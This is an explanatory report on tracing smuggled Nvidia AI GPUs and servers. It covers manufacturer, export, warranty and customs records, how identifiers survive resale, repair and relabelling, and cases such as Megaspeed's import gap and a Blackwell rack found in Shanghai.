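An investigator who has reliably read an identifier still needs a record that ties it to a sale. Few records contain both a number from inside a GPU and the name of the company that bought the finished server. The investigator normally has to trace the identifier through several companies' databases, and can't continue if one database has no number in common with the next. No central registry of accelerators connects these databases, though policy researchers have proposed one.

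### From the die to the customer

In the seized-server example, the hardware passed from Nvidia to server maker A, then to reseller B and operator C. A complete chain of records for one of those GPUs would contain six.

| Record | Number to look up | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's test record | Die ID | Module serial |
| Nvidia's assembly record | Module serial | Baseboard serial |
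| Nvidia's shipping record | Baseboard serial | A's name and the date |
| A's build record | Baseboard serial | Server serial |
| A's shipping record | Server serial | B's name and the date |
| B's sales record | Server serial | C's name |

Nvidia and the server makers don't publish how their databases work, so this chain is inferred from ordinary manufacturing practice. A company may combine two of these records or skip one.

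The foundry's data would come before the first row, but the only buyer they include is Nvidia. They can help an investigator who has a die's lot, wafer and coordinates but no PDI, because the packaging company may be able to match those coordinates to a package.

The first row depends on Nvidia having saved both the die ID and the serial number when it tested the finished module. If it saved only the serial number, a die ID can't be traced to a buyer unless the GPU still works and can report its serial number.

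### The server maker's build record

Individual accelerators become much harder to trace once they ship inside complete servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The server maker's build record removes most of that difficulty.

Suppose A bought 2,000 baseboards from Nvidia in one quarter and sold the resulting servers to 40 customers. Without a build record, the die ID can be traced only to A, which leaves 40 possible buyers. Dates can shorten the list. If Nvidia delivered this baseboard on 3 March, and A normally ships a server within eight weeks of receiving its baseboard, the buyer is probably a customer that A supplied in March or April. If there were nine such customers, A still couldn't tell which one bought this GPU. With a build record, A can look up the baseboard's serial, find the server's serial and name B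 as the buyer.

If the build record is missing, A can read the server's serial from the chassis label and look it up directly, but A would still need the build record to check that the GPUs are in their original chassis. This doesn't work for a loose module or a chassis that has lost its label.

Factories have commercial reasons to keep build records. When a supplier recalls a faulty power supply, the server maker has to find the customers who received one. But the record may be less detailed than a trace requires. A worker who installs a complete baseboard might scan only the board's serial, and then A can't match a GPU's serial without Nvidia's assembly record. An integrator that adds the GPUs later may not keep a build record at all. A factory's build record describes the server as it left the factory, so later repairs appear only in the service history.

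### Invoices and packing lists

An invoice shows who owes the money, usually with a model, a quantity and a price. Sellers of expensive equipment often put serial numbers on the packing list, which lists what is in the crates, so that the customer can check the delivery. This makes the packing list the simplest place to find a server's serial number next to a customer's name. The seller, the buyer, the freight company and the customs broker may all have copies, so an investigator can ask another if one refuses.

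The billing address can be in a different country from the hardware. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to Singapore but shipped less than 1 percent there (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). Anyone tracing hardware should therefore request the delivery address as well as the customer's name.

Some invoices give only the server model. Chinese tax records list 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers that the AI server company Sharetronic sold to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The models showed that the servers contained export-controlled chips, but not which chips or who had supplied them.

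Even a detailed sales record can misidentify the customer. The Wire China reports that in one US smuggling case, a man named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs from Lenovo for about $160 million through a company called Hao Global. Lenovo described this as an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who had falsified their identity and paperwork. A domestic sale needs no export filing, so investigators have one fewer document to compare with the invoice.

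### Export filings

For most commercial shipments from the United States, the exporter or its agent files a declaration called Electronic Export Information. It names the exporter and the foreign recipient (the consignee), and gives the destination, product classification, quantity, value and any export licence number. The form has no field for a server's serial number, although it has one for the identification number of a used vehicle. An investigator who starts with a serial number therefore has to find the shipment in the seller's records before using the declaration to see where the exporter said the goods were going.

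Many AI servers never pass through the United States. When a Taiwanese company ships one to Malaysia, the customs declarations are in Taiwan and Malaysia, although US export rules may still apply to the hardware. Gigabyte, whose hardware reportedly turned up in Shanghai, says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*. A licence application is also a useful record, because the applicant must tell the government who will receive the goods and what they are for.

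### How long the records last

The US Export Administration Regulations require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. The period runs from the latest of several events, including the export and any later re-export or diversion that the company knows about. If a company exported a server in March 2023, it could normally discard the paperwork in March 2028. If somebody diverted the server in May 2026 and the company knew about it, the company would have to keep the paperwork until May 2031. Once the government has requested records, a company can't destroy them without permission.

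Five years is short compared with the 30 years that states should keep manufacturing records for small arms under the UN's tracing instrument. The regulations also require exporters of most firearms to keep each weapon's serial number, make, model and calibre, but the general rule contains no such list for accelerators. A company that never recorded its GPUs' serial numbers could therefore keep every required document and still be unable to answer a trace request.

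| Record | Who holds it | Usual key | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer and packaging data | Foundry, packaging company, Nvidia | Lot, wafer and coordinates, or die ID | Company policy; five years at Amkor for commercial products |
| Nvidia's shipping record | Nvidia | Serial of the module, baseboard or rack | At least five years for covered exports |
| Build record | Server maker | Server serial | Company policy |
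| Invoice and packing list | Seller, buyer, freight company | Order number, sometimes server serial | At least five years for covered exports |
| US export filing | US government, exporter or its agent | Filing number | At least five years at the exporter |
| Warranty and support records | Server maker or Nvidia | Server or module serial | Company policy |

The build record is the weak point because it is a factory document, and the five-year rule may not cover it unless it is part of the paperwork for an export.

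### Who can demand them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the US Department of Commerce, can subpoena business records, and a federal grand jury can do the same in a criminal case. These powers work well against Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro, which are American companies. For records in Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore, US investigators usually need the company's cooperation or help from the local authorities. Journalists and research groups can only ask companies for their records, and they can't see US export filings because the law makes these confidential.

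Officials can ask a manufacturer for its sales records. In May 2025, Commerce investigators requested Nvidia's records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia hardware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The statement describes a request, not a subpoena, but Commerce could have issued a subpoena if Nvidia had refused. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities had also sought records on Megaspeed in late 2024.

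The request covered "indirect" sales, for which Nvidia depends on its partners' records. Nvidia has sought this information from partners before, asking Supermicro and Dell in late 2024 to audit their customers in Southeast Asia, according to a report by The Information that TrendForce cites.

In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The New York Times gives a less orderly account, in which Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*).

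### Warranty look-ups and support tickets

Several server makers let anyone check a warranty online by entering a serial number. On Dell's support site, a service tag can bring up the server's model, warranty dates, shipping date, country and original configuration. Lenovo's site lists a server's parts. The companies don't show strangers the customer's name, address or order number.

The country, shipping date and original configuration from a look-up can still help an investigator. If the look-up lists Malaysia as the country and the server is in Shanghai, the investigator has good reason to think somebody moved it, without sending a trace request. The shipping date narrows down when the first sale took place. If the original configuration lists H100 GPUs and the server now contains H200s, somebody has changed the baseboard, so the GPUs need a separate trace. The country is weaker evidence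 than the configuration because it may reflect a billing address or a later change to the registration.

The server maker's private support tickets normally include the customer's name, a contact person and the address for sending parts or a technician. Customers often attach logs that identify the server's GPUs. Some buyers also register a GPU directly with Nvidia. The H100 plug-in card came with a software subscription that the customer activated with the card's serial number, and the activation could link the card to a company that doesn't appear in Nvidia's sales records.

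Tickets are especially important for tracing replacement parts. When a GPU module fails under warranty, the server maker sends another module with a different serial. Nvidia's shipping record for the new module may lead only to the server maker's spare-parts depot. If the ticket lists both the old and new serials, it shows which customer received the replacement.

Support records are likely to omit smuggled servers, however, because anyone operating one has good reason not to send the manufacturer its serial number and address.

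### Customs and trade data

Importers also have to file customs declarations, and in some countries data companies collect and sell them. These records usually list the importer, the supplier, a description of the goods, the quantity and the value. They rarely include serial numbers, so investigators usually can't use them to trace a particular server, but they can reveal a commercial relationship that the importer and supplier would prefer to keep private.

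Records from the trade data platform ImportGenius identified Megaspeed as a buyer of Nvidia products. Its Malaysian subsidiary acquired nearly $2 billion worth of them, and most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. If Nvidia traced one of those GPUs through its own sales records, it would probably find the supplier, and the trade data would then connect the supplier to Megaspeed.

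Searches of shipment records depend on how the documents describe the goods. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth only about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS considers this an underestimate, partly because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. This kind of search would miss a smuggled server described as ordinary computer equipment.

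Quantities can also be ambiguous, since a declaration of 100 units could mean 100 GPUs, 800 GPUs in eight-GPU servers or 7,200 GPUs in Blackwell racks. An analyst can check the value per unit, which is probably about $300,000 for a server and $3 million for a rack.

Governments can inspect shipments as well as paperwork. In 2025 the US asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, Malaysian trade minister Zafrul Aziz told the Financial Times (Fortune, 2025). If customs officers recorded serial numbers during such checks, they would link those numbers to buyers, which ordinary declarations don't do.

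### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed's imports show how hard it is to reconcile two sets of records without serial numbers. Bloomberg published the original comparison in December 2025, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data. According to Cryptopolitan's summary, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs worth $4.6 billion between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's figure was about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 GPUs would be worth about $1.7 billion at the imports' average price of about $34,000 per GPU.

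Published accounts disagree about what Nvidia counted. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) treats the 86,000 as GPUs that Nvidia found when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. In *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Stanciuc (2026) says that Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through Nvidia's hardware partners. If the figure came from an audit, Nvidia may have known about every sale but been unable to find some of the hardware. If it was a count of sales, 50,000 GPUs reached Megaspeed through sales that Nvidia either didn't know about or left out.

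Unless the customs figures are wrong, Nvidia's figure of 86,000 must include GPUs that were in storage or whose sale it knew about only from paperwork, as well as any its staff saw in data centres. More than half of the 136,000 imported GPUs were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older models, and any 86,000 of the imports must include at least 18,000 Blackwells. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in data centres, according to Cryptopolitan.

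### Possible explanations for the gap

US officials suspect that some of the hardware went to China. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. During an inspection in Malaysia in late 2024, BIS officials reportedly found servers and GPUs still sealed in their crates. Tom's Hardware suggests they may have been awaiting re-export.

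The crates could also have a more innocent explanation. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. If it was rushing to beat that deadline, it could easily have bought more servers than its data centres could hold. But most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months by the time of Bloomberg's report, which is a long time to leave such expensive hardware unused.

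Timing might explain part of the gap. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company. If Nvidia's count omitted all of these chips, they would account for about a third of the missing 50,000, but it would be unclear who supplied them.

The customs total could be too high. It combines records from two countries, so a server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia might be counted twice unless the analysts removed the duplicate. Replacement parts could also inflate it, because a new GPU module counts as an import even if the broken one goes back to the manufacturer. Since the ban, Commerce has allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, according to Stanciuc. Nobody has shown that either effect is large, and it would take a great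 many repairs to explain tens of thousands of GPUs.

### Replies and the inventory audit

Nvidia's statements have become more definite. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". A month later, after checking more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of the GPUs, but it didn't disclose how many it had found in those warehouses. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that Nvidia "counted every one", according to Grunewald. Megaspeed denies smuggling and says it complies with US export controls.

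Investigators have not accepted these answers as final. Malaysia is examining whether a Megaspeed subsidiary exported its AI hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* reports that BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, so suppliers need a licence to send it anything covered by US export rules. The authorities had not filed charges by 7 December.

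Megaspeed announced its own audit on 12 November. It has hired a US law firm to take a comprehensive inventory of its GPUs and independently verify its compliance, according to *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (Cheong, 2026). Because Megaspeed chose the firm, outsiders will have to judge the result by the published evidence.

If auditors visited several sites over a few weeks and only counted GPUs, Megaspeed could move some from one site to the next and have them counted twice. Recording every module's serial number would expose this, because the same numbers would appear at both sites.

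With a list of serials, Nvidia could also compare the inventory with its shipping records and its partners' build records. This would show which GPUs partners had sold to Megaspeed but the auditors hadn't found, and which GPUs the auditors had found but Megaspeed had got from another seller. Customs officers or data centre operators elsewhere could then look for the missing GPUs by serial, which nobody can do knowing only that 50,000 are missing.

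## Which identifiers survive resale, repair and relabelling?

A server that left the factory with a complete set of matching numbers may have lost some of them by the time it reaches an investigator years later. This can happen without any deception, such as when an owner sells the server, a dealer takes it apart, or a technician replaces a faulty GPU. Each event affects different identifiers, so the ones that remain can help the investigator work out what happened to the hardware.

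Five events matter most:

- Intact resale: an owner sells a complete server.
- Break-up: a dealer sells one of the server's GPU modules separately.
- Warranty replacement: the manufacturer replaces one faulty GPU module, and the server stays in use.
- Board transplant: a repairer moves a GPU package to another circuit board.
- Relabelling: somebody changes labels or stored numbers to hide where the hardware came from.

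In the table, "yes" means that the original identifier is still with the hardware after the event. "Hardware" means the GPU for a break-up or a board transplant, and the server for any other event.

| Identifier | Intact resale | Break-up | Warranty replacement | Board transplant | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the GPU package | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | At risk |
| Die ID and attestation key | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
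| GPU device UUID | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| GPU board serial | Yes | Yes | No | No | Label at risk |
| GPU baseboard serial | Yes | No | Usually | Maybe | Label at risk |
| Chassis or server serial | Yes | No | Yes | Maybe | At risk |
| Management controller MAC | Yes | No | Yes | Maybe | At risk |
| Network card serial and MAC | Usually | No | Yes | Maybe | At risk |
| Memory module serials | Usually | No | Yes | Maybe | At risk |
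| Drive serials | Often not | No | Yes | Maybe | Label at risk |
| Asset tag | Often not | No | Yes | Maybe | At risk |

"Label at risk" means the printed number is easy to lose but the stored copy is more likely to survive. The "maybe" entries depend on whether the GPU goes back into its old server after the repair.

### Resale, whole or in parts

Hardware resold intact keeps almost all its identifiers. The main exceptions are asset tags, which a seller may remove because they belong to its own inventory, and drive serial numbers, which are lost when a company keeps or destroys the drives to protect its data. Many companies do this, so missing drives are normal in a second-hand server and aren't a sign of smuggling.

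Resale is more likely to leave gaps in the records than to damage the marks on the hardware. Nvidia's support entitlements identify the customer's account, the product and, where applicable, its serial number. A company can't transfer its entitlements, and Nvidia may end them when the product changes owners. Nvidia's warranty for the DGX Spark, its small desktop computer, likewise covers only the original purchaser. If operator C registered the seized server and later sold it, Nvidia's support records would probably still identify C. This would help an investigator looking for an early owner, but C's buyer may not appear in any manufacturer's records.

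Breaking up a server separates the GPU from everything the server maker numbered. Nvidia's records can still link a loose module to server maker A, but only A's build record can link it to reseller B. If the dealer sold the baseboard with its eight modules still attached, the baseboard serial would survive too, and A might find it easier to look up.

A server chassis keeps its label after its GPUs are removed, and somebody can install other GPUs in it. Suppose investigators find the chassis in Malaysia and three of its original GPUs in three Chinese cities. Each GPU looks like a separate case, but the server's build record could show that all three came from the same machine. The investigators could then focus on whoever had the server when it was last complete.

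### How a warranty replacement breaks the record

A warranty replacement changes less of the server than a break-up, but it can mislead an investigator more easily because the server looks intact. In Dell's procedure for replacing one H100, the technician swaps the GPU and its heat sink as a single part. The new module has its own package text, die ID, UUID and board serial, but nothing else in the server has to change.

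Some repairs change many serials at once. For one of its A100 servers, Dell supplies a replacement baseboard with eight new GPUs already attached. Installing it changes nine serials, so none of the GPUs would match the original build record, even though nobody had done anything wrong. Nvidia also appears to replace large assemblies in its own A100 servers. According to a reply in the forum thread *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU*, if the whole GPU tray fails, Nvidia sends a replacement, a technician installs it, and the faulty tray goes back to Nvidia.

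As with any replacement part, the support ticket is the best way to connect the new modules to a customer. If the manufacturer repaired a returned module and sent it to another customer as a spare, the same serial would have two recipients. How often this happens is unknown, but a trace request should ask for every recorded shipment of a serial, including returns.

Official replacements should be easier to follow in Nvidia's own servers. Its service manual for the DGX H100 and H200 tells customers to get a return number from Nvidia before sending anything back, and to install only replacements Nvidia supplies. If a DGX contains a GPU that appears in neither the build record nor the return records, somebody probably installed it outside this process.

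BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, says Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. In other countries it usually replaces a faulty GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years. An official replacement in a server found in Shanghai therefore probably dates from before the server reached China, unless the customer lied about the server's location. The date on the support ticket could help show when the server left its previous location.

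### Independent repairs in China

Owners of restricted GPUs in China have to use independent repairers. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that about a dozen small companies now offer this service. Both mostly repair H100s, along with A100s and other chips. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month and has a test room that can hold 256 servers. The other firm used to rent out GPUs and says it can repair up to 200 a month.

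If both worked at full capacity all year, they would make 8,400 repairs, equal to 6 percent of the 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of smuggling in 2024. This isn't the share of smuggled chips that need repair, because some of the repaired chips arrived in other years and others may have been repaired more than once. The number of repairs is likely to grow. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so most of the chips that arrived in 2024 and are still running could need repair by 2029.

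The prices also make repair attractive. The first firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800), and the second charges about a tenth of the GPU's original price. An owner who can't get a warranty replacement would have to pay many times more for another smuggled GPU.

Many repairs leave the GPU on its original board. The services Reuters lists include software testing, fan repair, finding and fixing faults in the circuit board or memory, and replacing broken parts. Tom's Hardware's *Busted 12VHPWR connector sidelines USD30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes a similar repair outside this market, in which an independent repairer called northwestrepair got an H200 card working again by bypassing part of its damaged power connection. The GPU stayed on its board, so its die ID and board serial would still match Nvidia's records.

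### When the GPU changes boards

Some repairers move GPUs between boards. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by an American hardware review channel, reports that independent shops in China salvage chips from the dead circuit boards of restricted GPUs. Staff at a shop in Zhengzhou, which tests about 50 graphics cards a day, described replacing the GPU as one of their main repairs.

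Gamers Nexus filmed the shop moving the GPU from an RTX 4090, a gaming card that is also under export controls, to a new custom board from another supplier. Staff had noted six earlier repairs on the old card itself and expected it to fail again. They also doubled the memory from 24 to 48 GB, using the old memory chips and an equal number of new ones. The job took about two hours, and the card worked. The shop puts its success rate at 99 percent.

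Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes a transplant that went less smoothly. Using a donor board, northwestrepair converted one gaming card into another, which almost never started.

When a chip is transplanted to another board, its die ID moves with it. The board serial, which investigators might expect to stay with the die ID, remains on the old board along with other marks, including the Zhengzhou shop's repair notes.

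Suppose Nvidia sold a module with a serial ending in 0041 to server maker A, and another ending in 7712 to server maker E. Both modules fail, and a repairer moves the working GPU from the first onto the board of the second. The repaired module's label and nvidia-smi both show the serial ending in 7712, so an investigator who asks Nvidia about that serial will be led to E. E did buy the board, but A bought the GPU. To trace the GPU to A, the investigator needs to ask about its die ID, which works only if Nvidia recorded it.

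The module's InfoROM can be misleading for the same reason. If it came with the board that went to E, its error counts and hours of use may be from the GPU that was previously on that board.

Memory IDs are a better check on a transplanted data centre GPU than on a converted gaming card. An H100's memory stacks are inside the package, so they would move with the GPU and their IDs would still match it. An RTX 4090's memory chips are on the circuit board, and the Zhengzhou shop could mix old and new ones.

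The evidence for transplants is much stronger for gaming cards than for A100s or H100s. TechPowerUp describes businesses in China that move the GPU and memory from RTX 4090s to locally made boards with slimmer coolers, so that more cards fit in a server. The leftover coolers and bare boards have flooded the Chinese resale market. In October 2026 a leaked video reportedly showed workshops doing the same with RTX 5090s. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware estimate that the workshops convert thousands of cards a day, but notes that the estimate is based on the leaked footage. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) also reports mass conversions, but it appears to rely on the same video, so it adds little support for the estimate.

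Gamers Nexus reports that people salvage restricted data centre GPUs from dead boards, but the transplant it filmed was of a gaming GPU. The forum reply about an H100 soldered onto a plug-in card shows that people in the field consider a data centre GPU transplant possible. Neither source shows how common such transplants are.

Gaming cards are also harder to trace after a transplant. Because nvidia-smi shows no board serial for GeForce cards, the serial may appear only on a sticker, which stays with the old card. The investigator then has only the identifiers in the silicon, and Nvidia's records may link those only to the company that made the original card.

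The old board and the GPU can end up in different countries. Gamers Nexus interviewed a Chinese national living in the US who bought graphics cards there, removed the GPUs and shipped them to companies in China. Searching export records or warehouses for the cards' serials would not find those GPUs, because the boards with the serials stayed in the US.

A label on a closed card doesn't prove that the GPU is inside. The forum thread *Nvidia RTX 3090 sent in to repairer was missing the GPU* discusses a card that arrived at a repair shop without its GPU or memory chips. One participant says that sellers in China reassemble stripped cards and sell them to unsuspecting buyers. Anyone auditing a warehouse should therefore power up at least a sample of the cards.

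### What relabelling can and can't change

Printed labels are the most vulnerable identifiers. The text on a GPU package is also at risk, as are any stored numbers that maintenance tools can rewrite. The die ID and attestation key should survive any relabelling.

Smugglers have relied on changes to the outside of the hardware. In one case, they relabelled Nvidia GPUs under the invented brand SANDKYAN, which didn't alter the GPUs' own identity. In another, they allegedly prepared dummy servers for inspectors, and a dummy can carry a convincing label when the real server is absent.

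Changing one label is easy, but it leaves dozens of other numbers in the server unchanged. To make a different server match a build record, a forger would need to know the numbers in that record and change the serials and addresses of the GPUs, network cards, memory modules and drives. If the record also included die IDs or UUIDs, the forger would need the original GPUs as well. Partial relabelling is therefore much more likely than a perfect forgery, and the numbers the forger missed can be enough for a trace.

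An investigator should also record where labels are missing, because a blank rectangle on the chassis shows where to look for a stored copy of the label's information. If only the network card still has its label, the card's maker may have a useful record.

### The most durable number may be hard to use

The die ID survives more of these events than the chassis serial, but far fewer people can use it. A journalist can enter a Dell service tag on a public warranty page but can't look up a GPU's die ID anywhere.

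A server maker could look up a seized server's chassis serial in its shipping records, but it probably couldn't use a GPU's die ID unless it had saved the GPU's details during testing.

Investigators need to check separately whether an identifier has survived and whether anyone has a record of it. An investigator who finds an intact server should start with the chassis serial number, since the seller is likely to have a record of it, then use the GPUs' identifiers to check whether they are the ones originally installed in that chassis. If a GPU is found loose or has been moved to another server, its die ID may be the only reliable identifier left, and tracing it depends on Nvidia's records.

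### Comparing a server with its build record

Suppose A's build record for the seized server includes the serials of the chassis, the baseboard and the eight GPUs. It also lists eight network cards and 32 memory modules. A saved the output of nvidia-smi from its final factory test, so it has the GPUs' UUIDs too.

An investigator reads the same identifiers from the recovered server and sends them to A. The table shows how many match in three possible cases.

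| Identifier | Number in A's record | Full match | One GPU differs | Only the chassis label matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chassis serial on the label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseboard serial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPU board serials | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| GPU UUIDs | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Network card MAC addresses | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Memory module serials | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

A full match is strong evidence that the server still contains the parts A installed. In that case, B was the first buyer of the complete server and A was the first buyer of the GPUs. The server could have been resold many times since, because reselling it intact doesn't change any of these numbers.

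If one GPU differs, it was most likely replaced in an ordinary repair. The investigator should first check for a copying error, especially if the two serials differ by a single digit. Next, A should search its support tickets for the missing serial and the new one. A ticket could be more useful than a full match, because it might give the name and address of operator C, who never appears in A's sales records. If there is no ticket, the new GPU may have come from another server, and the investigator should trace it separately.

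The relationship between the GPU's serial number and its UUID gives a further clue. The interpretations below assume that Nvidia calculates the UUID from the silicon, as its published code suggests.

| Board serial | UUID | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | The original module is still there |
| Differs | Differs | Somebody replaced the whole module |
| Differs | Matches | Somebody moved the original GPU to another board, or rewrote the stored serial |
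| Matches | Differs | Somebody put another GPU on the original board, or copied the original serial to a different board |

If the baseboard and all eight GPUs differ but the network cards and memory match, the chassis label may still be on its original server, because Dell's A100 repair would produce this result. The investigator can again check the support tickets for such a repair.

If only the chassis label matches, the trace to B applies to the server that originally carried the label, and probably not to the hardware now inside. Somebody may have moved the label or rebuilt the server in an old chassis. A can search its other build records for the numbers that didn't match. If they all belong to one other server, which A sold to F, the label was probably switched and F is the better lead. If they belong to six servers, somebody probably assembled this one from spare parts, and each GPU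 may have had a different first buyer.

The comparison works only if the build record comes directly from A. A seller could fake a record by copying the numbers from the server into a spreadsheet, and every number would then match.

### Why copies don't count twice

Nvidia's guide to finding a GPU's serial number shows that the same number appears on the label, in a bar code, in nvidia-smi, in the server's management controller and in Redfish responses. Agreement among all five helps rule out a copying mistake and makes it less likely that somebody changed only the label. The five readings aren't independent evidence that the GPU belongs in the server, because a forger who rewrote the stored serial and replaced the label, including its bar code, would make them all agree.

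Other pairs of numbers are also less independent than they look. Where Nvidia derived a network card's MAC address from its GUID, matching both is little more evidence than matching one. The same is true of a GPU's UUID and PDI.

Several serials can move as a group. A technician who moves a baseboard with eight GPUs to another chassis transfers nine serials at once, the baseboard's and the eight GPUs'. A match on all nine is strong evidence that the GPUs have stayed on their baseboard, but weak evidence that the baseboard has stayed in its chassis. Memory modules often move with the motherboard in the same way.

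Independent evidence comes from parts that have different makers and don't normally move together. In the full match above, the chassis label, the GPU assembly, the network cards and the memory all point to the same build record. A forger would have had to alter or transfer each of them separately, so their agreement is much more convincing than 50 matching readings from the GPU assembly alone.

### The order of examination

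An investigator should start with the steps that change the hardware least.

1. Photograph everything before touching it. The photographs should show the server's position in the rack, its cables, any seals or missing labels, and whether it is running. If it is running, the investigator should decide what to save before turning it off, because the network addresses in use and some logs may disappear when the power goes off.

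2. Record every label. A close photograph should accompany each transcription, and a second person should check the characters. Scanning the bar code can catch mistakes in the printed number. The investigator should also note which part carries each label.

3. Read the identifiers electronically. The management controller usually comes first. The investigator should copy the drives before starting the server, then start it from a clean disk with the network disconnected and save the complete output of nvidia-smi. Any attestation that requires new settings or firmware should wait until these readings are safe.

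4. Match each electronic reading to a physical position. The numbering can differ between programs. In one Lenovo server, the B200 in socket 2 appears as slot 24 in the management controller and as module 2 in nvidia-smi, according to Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard*. An investigator who confused these numbers could remove the wrong GPU or attribute its serial to another one.

5. Dismantle the server last, and only if the remaining questions justify it. The investigator should label each socket and photograph each part before and after removing it. Some servers also need special equipment. Lenovo requires a set of brackets for servicing B200 GPUs and their cold plates, so the investigator may need the manufacturer's help.

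The server's design affects how much each step of dismantling reveals. Dell's procedure for removing the A100 baseboard has a technician take off eight GPU heat sinks and six others from the chips that connect the GPUs. The investigator can then photograph the text on the GPU packages once they are clean. In Dell's H100 server, the GPU and heat sink come out together, so removing a module exposes its labels but not the text on the package. The investigator should separate the GPU from its heat sink only if the electronic readings conflict or the GPU no longer works.

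## How have traces of AI hardware worked in practice?

People who try to trace AI hardware often can't examine it in person. In November 2026, reporters traced an Nvidia rack in Shanghai from a number in a loan filing. Two years earlier, a laboratory had a processor but no serial number, so the trace relied on the design of the silicon. In two US criminal cases, defendants allegedly moved or replaced the labels that an investigator would normally read first.

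### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai. One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators that month included the rack's serial number, according to Bloomberg's report, which The Business Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

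Someone who holds a smuggled rack would rather keep its serial number private. But a lender whose loan is secured by the rack has a reason to record the number, because it must be able to show which rack it can take if the borrower stops paying.

Stan (2026), in *Blackwell rack found at Alice Huang-linked Shanghai site, Bloomberg reports*, describes how Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte had built the rack. They asked Gigabyte who had first bought it, but the company declined to answer, citing company policy. Up to this point, nobody had needed access to the rack or to any private record, but the reporters had identified only the maker.

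Two days later, on 29 November, Gigabyte said in a market disclosure that the serial number belonged to a sample unit it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 under an export licence, according to a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (黃, 2026, *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞*). At a press conference the next day, Gigabyte still did not name the customer. It said the customer accounted for a small share of its revenue, and that it believed it had since sent the customer further small shipments.

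The timing suggests that publicity prompted Gigabyte's disclosure. Bloomberg published its report on a Friday, and Gigabyte issued the disclosure on Sunday evening, before trading resumed in Taiwan. Its shares still fell by as much as 6.8 percent on Monday morning.

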